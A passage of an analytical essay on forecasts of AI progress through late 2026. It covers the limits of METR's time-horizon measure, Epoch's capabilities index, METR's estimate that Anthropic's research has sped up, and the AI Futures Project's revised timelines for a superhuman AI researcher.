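Forecasters who assumed that the exponential trend since 2019 would continue underestimated progress in early 2026, as did those who expected a plateau. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to just over four hours by February 2026, a third of the estimate for Opus 4.6. METR changed its set of test tasks between the two models' estimates, but that explains only part of the gap.

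### Where METR's measurements stop

The two-part forecast diverges from the exponential in July 2026. Several months have passed since then, but METR's measure has no data from that period to test the forecast. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the chart ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

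In its February 2026 progress report, METR described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of them. Estimating a model's horizon requires plenty of tasks that it fails, and when few are left, the estimate depends more on how the analyst fits the curve. When METR corrected one modelling mistake in March, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

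Some evidence suggests that progress continued past a time horizon of 16 hours. In June 2026 METR reported that current agents could complete certain tasks that would take people weeks. This isn't a time horizon of weeks, because that would require success on half of a broad range of such tasks.

Making longer tasks would not fully solve the problem, because it is unclear what a very long horizon means. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR pointed out that all its longer tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. Researchers who chose different but reasonable sets of tasks could find quite different trends.

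Even the shorter horizons are easy to misread. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, so a task that takes them eight hours might take an employee who knows the project much less time. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

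Nguyen and Fithian raise a more basic problem with treating the horizon as a trend. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, letting the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in 2023, so some of the rapid growth that followed was in the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. But the pace of underlying progress could change while the doubling time stays steady, and the doubling time could also change because of the tasks.

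Epoch AI's capabilities index avoids the 16-hour ceiling by combining many tests, and Epoch can add harder ones. But its points have no meaning outside the index, so nobody can convert them into hours of work. In November 2026, Epoch still estimated that the best models' scores were rising by 14 points a year. This is evidence against a plateau beginning in July, though a line fitted to two years of data would take a while to show one.

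### Forecasts of a speed-up

In some of the most detailed forecasts, the present trend ends because AI starts to do much of the research that improves AI. The strongest evidence for this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had mattered more at the start.

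The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Other ways of analysing the same tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble messier work.

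Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its predictions forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

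They calculate that AI is now progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would at historical rates. This matches METR's numbers, since a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the same calculation gives only 1.3.

The group then used several methods to estimate an arrival date:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027.
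- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-up that AI companies' staff report in their own work gives mid-2028.
- Running the group's full model, and keeping only the runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

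The first three methods are themselves extrapolations of trends, mostly recent ones. Only the full model includes the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which then produces better AI. But that model had just failed a test. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion. That miss is probably a reason to trust all the model's dates less, including the new ones.

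The group's earlier forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared events with their scenario *AI 2027* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. They had therefore erred in both directions within a year. To their credit, they publish numbers and dates, so others can check their forecasts.

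Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have also stopped relying on time horizons because, as they explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon should grow faster than exponentially as models improve. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives one argument that it should, which is that an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for a task lasting weeks should need little more skill for one lasting months.

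Other mechanisms point to a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Developers could expand that kind of training very quickly while it was a small part of their compute budgets, but once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the total budget. Leaving automation aside, Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected progress to slow as training compute and research staff grew more slowly. Whether the trend speeds up or slows down depends on whether automation outweighs these limits, and METR's study is the best evidence so far that it did in October 2026.

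By Gott's rule, the pace that Anthropic reached in October 2025 has about an even chance of lasting until the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect the pace to rise before then, and a shortage of chips or money could make it fall. Either change would fit the rule equally well. At Anthropic's present pace, 2027 would bring about as much progress as two years did before October 2025. That would become four years' worth if the pace doubled again in January 2027, or one year's worth if it fell back to the old rate.
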